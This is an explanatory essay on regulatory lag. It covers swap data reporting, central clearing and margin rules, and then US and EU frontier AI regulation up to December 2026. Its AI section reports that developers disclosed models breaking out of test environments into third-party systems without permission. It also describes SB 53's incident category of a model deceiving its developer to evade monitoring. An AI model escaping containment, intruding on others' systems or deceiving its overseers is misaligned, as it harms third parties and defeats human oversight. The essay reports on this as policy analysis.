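The banks would still not have known about their customer's bets at other banks, because repositories do not publish names. The SEC proposed a remedy in December 2021. As summarised by AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds, the proposal would have required anyone with a large enough position in security-based swaps to report nine items of information, including the holder's identity and any related holdings, such as the shares themselves. The SEC would then have published the positions. Each bank could have seen that its customer had made the same bet elsewhere, but competitors could also have seen this and traded against the holder.

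The London Metal Exchange had a similar problem in March 2022, when the price of nickel more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne. Tsingshan, a Chinese metals company, had bet that the price would fall. According to press reports, its position was more than 150,000 tonnes, with only about 30,000 on the exchange. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which had made offsetting trades on the exchange. The exchange could see the banks' positions but did not know that so many of them depended on one company's ability to pay. It suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades, which angered investors who had profited from the rise.

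Dealers in Britain had to report private derivatives to repositories, but the reports were for regulators, and it was the exchange that had to manage the nickel market from day to day. Later in 2022 the exchange began requiring its members to report private positions in metals every week. The case suggests that the body responsible for acting needs access to the data, since reports held by another authority may not help it.

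National boundaries leave further gaps. The CFTC has repeatedly excused certain dealers from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and Switzerland from reporting some swaps with non-US parties, as *CFTC Extends Relief to Non-US SDs from Swap Data Reporting Requirements* explains. This avoids duplicate reports when the dealer's home country already collects the data. But if a fund outside the United States spreads its trades over dealers in several countries, no one can see its whole position without combining the national records.

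### Where the SEC's data rules stand in 2026

The SEC never adopted the position-reporting plan, the proposal that most directly addressed what Archegos's banks could not see. On 12 June 2025, more than four years after Archegos collapsed, the agency withdrew 14 proposals, according to *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, 2025). The plan was among them, according to freewritings.law (2025).

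Firms still report individual trades under an arrangement that was meant to be temporary. Since November 2021, they have relied on the SEC's promise not to take action against them over specified parts of its reporting rules if they follow the CFTC's rules instead. The promise was due to expire in November 2025, but the SEC (2025) extended it to 5 November 2029 because it needed more time to decide whether to align its rules with the CFTC's. Parts of the rules the SEC adopted in 2015 may therefore never operate as written. Little is lost in practice, because the CFTC's rules cover much the same information and firms can use one system for both.

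In their joint request of June 2026, the two agencies asked 27 questions about their rules, including which fields are of little use and whether firms should have to correct small errors in the data on contracts that have ended. SIFMA AMG (2026), which represents asset managers, replied in August that the two sets of rules could be brought closer together without a complete overhaul. Cutting fields could make the data more reliable if the remaining fields are those needed to add up a firm's exposures. The agencies had not proposed any changes by early December.

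The SEC has also delayed two related rules it adopted in October 2023. One requires investment managers to report large short positions, which are bets that a share's price will fall, and the other requires reports of securities lending. On 3 December 2025 the agency postponed compliance for another two years, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Further Extends Relief from Compliance with New Short Sale Reporting*.

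It still enforces the reporting duties that are in force. On 1 December 2026 it announced a settlement with three Morgan Stanley swap dealers over reporting violations, as Newsroom America reported.

A week earlier, the SEC had proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. A group of 29 exchanges and industry associations runs it, and the industry pays for it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and operate the system with money from Congress, and that the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. The quality of the regulator's main record of the stock market would then depend on its annual budget.

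## Since 2009: central clearing and margin

Trade reports protect people only if a regulator reads them in time and acts on them. Central clearing and margin make the parties to a trade set money aside against losses, whether or not a regulator has noticed a problem. The G20 leaders agreed in 2009 to send standardised derivatives through clearing houses, and in 2011 they called for margin on the rest.

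### How a clearing house works

Suppose three dealers have signed interest rate swaps with one another, and rates have since moved. Dealer A now owes B $100 million, B owes C $90 million, and C owes A $70 million. Each pair has only one contract, with nothing to net against it. If A goes bankrupt, B could lose $100 million and might then be unable to pay C.

A clearing house, or central counterparty, breaks this circle by replacing each contract with two. Instead of a swap with B, A has one with the clearing house, which has a matching swap with B. Each dealer now has a single counterparty and can net all its swaps:

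| Dealer | Owes the others | The others owe it | Net position with the clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $70 million | Pays $30 million |
| B | $90 million | $100 million | Receives $10 million |
| C | $70 million | $90 million | Receives $20 million |

Debts of $260 million have shrunk to one payment of $30 million into the clearing house and two payments out of it totaling the same amount. The clearing house's contracts always offset one another, so it loses money only if a member fails to pay.

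To protect itself, the clearing house collects variation margin at least once a day, so A has to pay its $30 million promptly and cannot let losses build up. Every member also posts initial margin in case that member fails. Members also pay into a default fund, which covers any losses beyond the failed member's margin.

Suppose A goes bankrupt before paying its $30 million. The clearing house still has to pay B and C. It also has to sell A's contracts to other firms, and by the time it has done so, prices have moved and cost it another $10 million. It might cover the $40 million in this order:

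1. $32 million from A's initial margin
2. $3 million from A's own contribution to the default fund
3. $1 million from the clearing house's capital
4. $4 million from B's and C's contributions to the default fund

B and C lose $4 million between them, whereas B alone could have lost $100 million without clearing. The clearing house's own money is at risk before theirs, which gives it a reason to demand enough margin from everyone.

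### When clearing one product raises exposure

Dealers usually trade several products with each other and net them all under one agreement. If they clear only one product, it drops out of that agreement. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) gives an example in which B owes A $100 million on credit default swaps and A owes B $150 million on interest rate swaps. After netting, B can lose at most $50 million if A fails. Once the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, B can lose up to $150 million.

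Clearing has to save more through netting among many dealers than it loses through netting across products. Duffie and Zhu model N dealers trading K types of product, with exposures that are random, independent and of similar size. Such exposures partly cancel out, so netting four of them together gives an expected exposure only twice that of one, because it grows with the square root of the number. Leaving out a constant, each dealer's total expected exposure is:

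Without clearing: (N − 1) × √K

With one product cleared: (N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1)

The last term is the dealer's exposure to the clearing house. With four products, clearing one raises the total from 18 to about 18.6 if there are ten dealers, but lowers it from 38 to about 37.3 if there are 20. Clearing one product lowers the total only if at least 15 dealers take part.

The result also depends on how risky the cleared product is. In 2009 a group of dealers was preparing to clear credit default swaps. Duffie and Zhu calculated that, with eight dealers, this would reduce exposure only if a typical dealer's exposure on those swaps was at least 88% of its exposure on everything else combined. With 26 dealers the threshold fell to 41.7%, but they still thought credit default swaps were unlikely to reach it.

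In the published article, Duffie and Zhu (2011) add that clearing different products in separate clearing houses always leaves more exposure than clearing them all in one. In the ten-dealer example, one clearing house for all four products would cut the total from 18 to 6, while four separate ones would cut it only to 12. The result is therefore more an argument against clearing a small part of the market, and against splitting clearing among many clearing houses, than an argument against clearing itself.

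Duffie and Zhu described their model as too simple to give reliable magnitudes. It measures exposure before collateral and leaves out how one dealer's failure can cause another's. A later paper, *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, extends the model to other patterns of trading and finds cases where clearing raises the average exposure but makes it less variable. A regulator who worries mainly about rare, very large losses might accept that trade-off.

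### Margin on uncleared trades

Dealers can avoid a duty to clear standardised swaps by altering a swap until no clearing house will accept it. Margin rules for uncleared trades make this less attractive. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a standard in September 2013. It requires large financial firms to exchange variation margin and to post initial margin to each other. The initial margin has to cover all but the worst 1% of price moves over ten days. Clearing houses typically base initial margin for swaps on price moves over five days, so an uncleared swap often needs more margin than a similar cleared one.

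The standard took nine years to come fully into force. It applied first to the largest groups, with more than €3 trillion of uncleared derivatives, on 1 September 2016. Variation margin requirements took effect for the other covered firms on 1 March 2017, according to Clifford Chance's *Margin for uncleared derivatives*. Initial margin requirements were due to reach the smallest of these firms in September 2020. In 2019 the two standard-setters gave groups with less than €50 billion of uncleared derivatives an extra year, and the Covid-19 pandemic then delayed the last two phases by another year, as the Association of Corporate Treasurers reported. The final phase began in September 2022, twelve years after Dodd-Frank.

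The initial margin rules have a permanent threshold of €8 billion. According to the Basel Committee, a group averages its month-end notional amounts of uncleared derivatives for March, April and May. If the average is above €8 billion, the rules apply for a year from 1 September to its trades with other firms they cover. A growing firm therefore comes under the rules without a regulator having to decide that it should.

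Both parties to an uncleared trade have to agree on the amount of initial margin, which would be difficult if each used its own model, so ISDA wrote a shared one, the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM). In simplified form, it takes the change in a contract's value for each small move in a price and multiplies it by a risk weight, an estimate of how far that price could move in ten days. For example, a five-year swap on $100 million might gain or lose about $44,500 for each 0.01 percentage point change in interest rates. If the risk weight is 0.60 percentage points, the margin is about $2.7 million. If markets become more volatile and ISDA raises the weight to 0.75 points, the margin rises to about $3.3 million. The full model does this for many kinds of risk and lets some of them offset each other.

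### Requirements that rise without a new rule

Regulators set the level of protection, and the margin needed to meet it depends on measured risk. A riskier position therefore requires more margin without anyone first having to notice the danger, get legal authority and write a new rule. A rule that set a fixed dollar amount for each contract would need an amendment every time markets changed.

Clearing houses can respond within days because they recalculate margin continually from recent prices. Initial margin requirements on cleared derivatives, both exchange-traded and privately traded, rose by roughly $300 billion in March 2020, when the pandemic hit financial markets, according to the BIS's *BCBS, CPMI, IOSCO finalise analysis margining practices during March 2020 market turmoil* (2022). Requirements on uncleared derivatives stayed fairly stable, partly because SIMM's risk weights change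 only when ISDA recalibrates the model.

The model's performance in 2020 drew criticism. Regulators asked for more frequent and predictable updates, while firms complained when ISDA made an unscheduled one, according to *Why Isda ditched ‘off-cycle’ updates for Simm*. In 2025, ISDA moved to two recalibrations a year. One re-estimates the whole model, and the other re-estimates only the main risk weights. ISDA expected each to take seven and a half months, including the notice that some regulators require. The current version took effect on 11 July 2026 and uses data up to the end of 2025, according to ISDA (2026). Its newest data was therefore more than six months old when firms started using it.

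The industry maintains the model, and supervisors check it. Scott O'Malia, the former CFTC commissioner who had criticised the agency's swap data, now runs ISDA. He told European firms in *Get Ready to Submit EU ISDA SIMM Applications* (2025) that they had to apply for permission to use the model before the July 2025 version took effect. On 1 March 2026 the European Banking Authority became the central validator of such models in the European Union. It has since proposed that firms send it regular reports so that it can monitor SIMM's performance, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on reporting framework for validation and monitoring of ISDA SIMM* (2026).

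### How much of the market firms now clear

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its study of why firms clear, the FSB's *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018), gives the figures for 2009 and 2018 below. Those for 2025 are ISDA's, from BIS data:

| Estimated share cleared, by notional amount | 2009 | Early 2018 | End of 2025 |
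|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate derivatives | 24% | 60% | 65% |
| Credit default swaps | 5% | 38% | 54% |

At the end of 2025, clearing houses were a party to 78.8% of interest rate derivatives and 70.2% of credit default swaps. These shares are higher than those in the table because they count some trades twice. Suppose dealers make two swaps of equal size and clear one of them. The cleared swap becomes two contracts, so clearing houses are a party to two of the three contracts on record, or 67%, although the dealers cleared only half their trades. The table corrects for this by assuming that all cleared trades were originally between dealers, which makes its figures minimum estimates.

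Clearing of interest rate derivatives grew mostly in the early years. The uncorrected share was already close to 75% in mid-2015 and then levelled off, according to BIS figures in Global Trading's *Uncleared Derivative Volumes Hold Steady*. The share is higher in some national markets. In Canada, clearing houses handled 95.7% of interest rate derivatives and 51.3% of credit derivatives in late 2025, according to Wealth Professional's *OSC pegs Canada's OTC derivatives market at $121 trillion* (2026). Firms still clear few currency derivatives. Many of these involve exchanging the full notional amount, which makes clearing harder, and *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* notes that other systems already protect many of those payments.

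The legal duty to clear explains only part of the growth in clearing. By mid-2015, a year before the European duty began, German dealers were clearing 90% of their new standard euro swaps with each other, but only 20% of those with customers. The customer share had passed 70% by mid-2017, as the duty spread to customers. The duty therefore seems to have mattered more for customers than for dealers, who had other reasons to clear, including lower capital requirements.

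Margin rules gave firms another reason to clear trades. Clearing of inflation swaps and some currency contracts was voluntary, but it began to rise sharply around September 2016, when the largest dealers first had to post initial margin on uncleared trades. The FSB study also included a survey in which 20 of the 21 largest dealers priced hypothetical trades. A ten-year dollar swap cost about 30% more uncleared than cleared when both sides had to post initial and variation margin.

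The dealers knew the purpose of the survey, so their prices are weaker evidence than the trading data. In separate questions, neither dealers nor customers ranked the margin rules among their main reasons for clearing, and 87% of dealers said capital rules had encouraged them to clear. The study concluded that the reforms together gave dealers and large customers a reason to clear, but gave smaller customers less reason because they faced high fixed costs and had fewer trades to net.

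Firms now hold much more money against losses. At the end of 2025, clearing houses required $423.5 billion of initial margin on interest rate derivatives and credit default swaps. The largest firms had collected another $524.7 billion of initial margin and $1.0 trillion of variation margin on uncleared trades. AIG, by contrast, had posted no initial margin on its mortgage swaps.

Official reviews have been favourable, though the reviewers were largely assessing their own work. The FSB's *Review of OTC derivatives market reform* (2017) found meaningful progress in reducing risk to the financial system but said the reforms had taken longer than intended. By 2022, 18 of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions had final rules requiring more capital for uncleared derivatives, and the others had interim rules, according to Markets Media's *FSB Reports on OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022). The Basel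 Committee's *Global standard-setting bodies publish assessment of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) reported no material problems with the margin standard and proposed no changes.

### Margin calls in a crisis

Because margin rises with risk, firms have to find cash when it is scarcest. On 9 March 2020, clearing houses called for $140 billion of variation margin, the most on any day of that crisis. Variation margin passes from losers to winners, so it doesn't reduce the total cash in the financial system. But a firm may have to pay before it receives what others owe it, and the winners may hold on to the cash. Initial margin is a heavier burden because it stays locked up. Firms that sell assets to raise the money can push prices down further and trigger more margin calls.

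It is uncertain how much margin calls contributed to the turmoil of March 2020, since companies and investors were also hoarding cash for other reasons. Without margin, the losses would still have existed, but the firms on the winning side would have had to trust the losers to pay. Regulators can limit swings in margin requirements. European rules require clearing houses to do so, for example by adding a 25% buffer to margin in calm markets and drawing it down when markets are under stress.

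The British pension fund crisis of September 2022 is a clearer case of collateral calls making a fall in prices worse. Pension funds owe payments decades into the future, and the value of those obligations rises when long-term interest rates fall. Many funds protected themselves with interest rate swaps and by buying government bonds with borrowed money. Both gain value when rates fall and lose it when they rise. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. The funds had to post more collateral, so they sold government bonds to raise cash, which pushed rates higher and led to further collateral calls.

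On 28 September the Bank of England stepped in to stop the spiral, buying £19.3 billion of bonds over the following two weeks. Higher rates had also reduced the value of the pensions owed, so most of the pension funds were solvent but had too little cash ready. Swaps were only part of the problem, because much of the borrowing was through short-term loans backed by the bonds. British regulators then told the pooled funds, which many pension schemes used, to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in rates of at least 2.5 percentage points. This approach keeps the margin requirement and makes firms prepare to meet it.

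### Losses beyond the margin

Margin also depends on someone measuring the risk correctly. In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had a large bet on the difference between Nordic and German electricity prices, which he cleared through Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house. His contracts were exchange-traded, but they had the same protections as cleared swaps. On 10 September the price difference moved by about 17 times its normal daily change, and he could not meet his margin call.

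Closing his position cost about €114 million more than he had posted. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million of this from its own capital, and its default fund for commodities paid the other €107 million, nearly two-thirds of the fund. The other members had to refill it within days. The fund worked, in that no other member failed, but members who had no part in the bet paid most of the excess loss because the clearing house had asked for too little margin. Sweden's financial regulator later fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for deficiencies in its risk management.

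A larger clearing house would be much harder to rescue, and a few now handle most swaps. In the first quarter of 2026, the London-based LCH cleared 96% of the main type of dollar interest rate swap ($77.9 trillion of $81.4 trillion), according to *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share* (2026) by the data company Clarus. Duffie and Zhu point out that clearing houses failed in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. None of them was nearly as important to world finance as LCH is today.

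Customers' access to clearing also depends on a few banks. Most firms are not members of a clearing house and have to clear through a member. In 2018 the FSB found that five bank-owned firms accounted for more than 80% of customers' margin on interest rate swaps in the United States, Britain and Japan. At one large clearing house, most customers cleared through only one member. If that member failed, they would need another to take over their trades quickly, and some market participants doubted that this would work. The study also found that a capital rule meant to make banks safer could discourage them from offering client clearing, because the rule did not count customers' margin as reducing the bank's exposure.

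Spreading the business over more clearing houses would make each less critical, but Duffie and Zhu's result implies that it would also reduce netting and raise exposures. The European Union has accepted some of that downside by requiring certain firms to keep active accounts at clearing houses inside the Union. The effect has been small so far. Clarus' *Rates derivatives CCP shares show mixed Q2 dynamics* (2026) reports that Eurex, LCH's German rival, cleared 12.4% of euro swaps in the second quarter of 2026, down 0.8 percentage points, and LCH cleared the rest.

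## 2023 to December 2026: the rules frontier AI developers face

Congress gave regulators their powers over swaps in one statute two years after the 2008 crisis, but it has passed no equivalent law for frontier AI. The binding rules come from the European Union and three American states, while the federal government relies mainly on promises that the largest developers signed in September 2026.

### From a federal order to state laws

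President Biden imposed the first federal duties on frontier developers through an executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The order used the Defense Production Act, an existing law that lets the president demand information from industry, so it did not need a vote in Congress. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results.

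The order also directed federal experts to write guidance. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) lists guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models and frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had used existing powers to act quickly, but his successor could also revoke the order quickly.

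California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and appointed a working group, which reported in June 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the bill's successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying mainly on transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom signed it in September 2025, citing the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year, and Illinois followed in 2026.

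| Measure | Proposed | Enacted | In force | Penalties possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| US executive order | No proposal stage | 30 October 2023 | 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Set none of its own |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
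| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | By May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same dates as the duties |

The last column gives the date from which an authority can penalise a frontier developer, which may be long before it first does so. For the EU AI Act, this is the date from which the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models.

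### What the laws require

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers worked most of them out after ChatGPT appeared. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model.

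The three state laws closely resemble one another. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it considers a model too risky, and what it does in that case. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon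 of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escape its developer's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. All but one of the listed incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

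Illinois shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also added an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars auditor fees that depend on the findings. Large developers must also register with the state and share the cost of administering the law.

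When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she announced an oversight office for frontier developers within the Department of Financial Services. That department succeeded the state insurance regulator that had decided "naked" credit default swaps were not insurance.

The maximum penalties differ widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is up to $600 million. The state penalties alone are unlikely to deter a company of that size, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

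The laws also handle outdated definitions differently. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature, which has to vote on any change. California's approach is still better than the ozone law that Marchant described, which made no allowance for change.

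### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration at first opposed new duties on developers and later moved towards voluntary checks. On 21 May 2026 the president called off the signing of an AI order, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls this the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI, though developers can decline.

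Then several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third-party systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. Some AI executives called for slower development.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. The two-page document commits each company to four things, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

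1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
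4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no penalties or regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", according to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). None of the four commitments requires a company to send the government its auditor's findings.

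A signatory could still face a penalty indirectly, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company writes the accord's auditor and board committee into its framework and then drops them, California's attorney general could sue. But the company could amend the framework first, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers.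 The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and the control of models.

One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. That week the leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

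The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim" to have met. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it has assessed any of its controls.

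The government's AI testers may also be losing some independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may make it harder for the centre to publish findings that embarrass the administration or its partners.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

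Congress has spent more time debating state AI laws than writing a federal one. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried to attach it to other must-pass legislation later that year and failed.

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed several agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because preemption has to rest on a federal statute or the Constitution. The lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025),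 in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, therefore expected the order to face legal hurdles and its effect to be uncertain. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use the models. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53, and could be liable for up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. Trahan's office said the state frontier laws would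 be "federalized", with federal standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers that state attorneys general could still enforce.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. States could no longer respond to new dangers from how companies develop models, even if Congress did nothing further. But the bill's daily penalty is much heavier than California's, and the preemption would expire. The bill's value therefore depends on whether Congress would update the federal rules within the three years, and Congress's record on AI gives little reason to expect that.

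In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat, were negotiating a stronger proposal. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, and they had not published a text.

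Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord at the end of September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said then that technological advances had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Neither draft had become law by early December.

### How the politics compare with 1998

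The states are now in roughly the same position as the CFTC in 1998, trying to use their powers while parts of the federal government try to stop them. Congress gave the Treasury the moratorium it wanted on the CFTC within months, but it refused to impose one on the states. That left them free to pass the laws that developers now have to obey.

Officials again say the industry needs certainty, but the uncertainty is different. Rubin and Summers feared that courts would void existing swaps. Supporters of preemption want to spare developers from following many different state laws. This problem is still small for frontier developers because the three state laws are so similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they amount to a national standard in practice. Developers also face uncertainty because there are so few rules. Duball reports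 that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots because it is unclear which laws apply. The 2000 act gave swap dealers certainty by removing rules, but AI developers might get more certainty from a law that defines their duties.

The argument about foreign competition has also returned. In 1998 Greenspan and Summers worried that swap dealers would move their business to London. The December 2025 order aims to preserve American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and in May Trump was concerned about China. Moving abroad would not help an American developer much, since European law applies to any model sold in Europe. A rule could still slow American developers while Chinese ones continued, which is a more serious objection than the one about London. Its force depends on how much the rule delays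 development, and publishing a framework or reporting an incident should delay it very little.

A working group is again studying the subject while companies keep to voluntary commitments. The closest precedent for the accord is the Derivatives Policy Group of 1995, which also had six member firms. The older agreement gave the government more in one respect, because its members sent regulators quarterly data on their largest exposures. The accord goes further on internal oversight, requiring an outside auditor and a board committee. It also covers more of its industry's leaders than the 1995 agreement did, although Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

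The voluntary derivatives standards gave officials a reason not to legislate, and the accord could do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". Duball describes it as a stopgap. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its message to the companies is to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. It is too early to tell whether the accord has weakened support for legislation, because Congress was already deadlocked when the companies signed it.

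Working groups can lead to weaker rules or to new ones. The President's Working Group took more than a year to report on OTC derivatives, then recommended removing most financial ones from the CFTC's jurisdiction. California's governor appointed a group after his veto, and its work led to a law within a year. He had told the group to design a policy for regulating frontier models, and the legislature, which had already passed one bill, was waiting to pass another. The federal task force has a shorter deadline than either group, but the president who appointed it opposes legislation.

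The largest difference from 1998 is that enforceable law already exists. After 2000, no American authority set conditions on most swaps, and dealers faced no equivalent of the EU AI Act abroad. Even if Congress never acts, frontier developers will have to publish frameworks, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, pay for audits. But SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law, so a broad preemption act without equivalent duties could remove many of the state requirements.

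AI developers' attitude to regulation also differs from that of derivatives dealers, who wanted regulators to leave them alone in 1998. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been the most prominent advocate of slowing development in 2026. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Support for regulation in general may not extend to any particular bill, and a large company can also gain from rules that smaller rivals find costly. Still, a legislator who wants to act in 2026 can cite the industry's own warnings, which Brooksley Born could not do.

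The harms are also easier to see than the danger Born was asking about, which few people outside finance had noticed. AI developers disclosed their models' break-ins themselves, and at least one break-in has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. These incidents have led the administration, which had opposed new duties, to seek commitments, but not to support a law.

### Which delay is longest

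For frontier AI, getting legal authority has been the longest of the four delays that make up regulatory lag. Four years after ChatGPT's release, no US federal agency has general authority to set safety requirements for frontier models. In the European Union, about 38 months passed between the Commission's proposal and the final act. In California, almost 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, or nine months counting SB 53 alone.

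During those 20 months OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, an average of one major model every four months. Other developers kept a similar pace. If a legislature had started work when one model came out, several newer models would have replaced that model by the time the legislature voted.

Officials learned that frontier AI models existed sooner than they learned about swaps. Swaps were private contracts, while developers announce new models publicly, and the first federal order came less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Officials may still be slow to learn about dangerous capabilities or incidents inside a company.

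States have written their rules faster than regulators did under Dodd-Frank, because legislatures put most of the requirements into the statutes and left the technical detail to developers' own frameworks. The European Union needed a separate code of practice to explain the duties its AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. Experts finished the code in July 2025, more than two months after the act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

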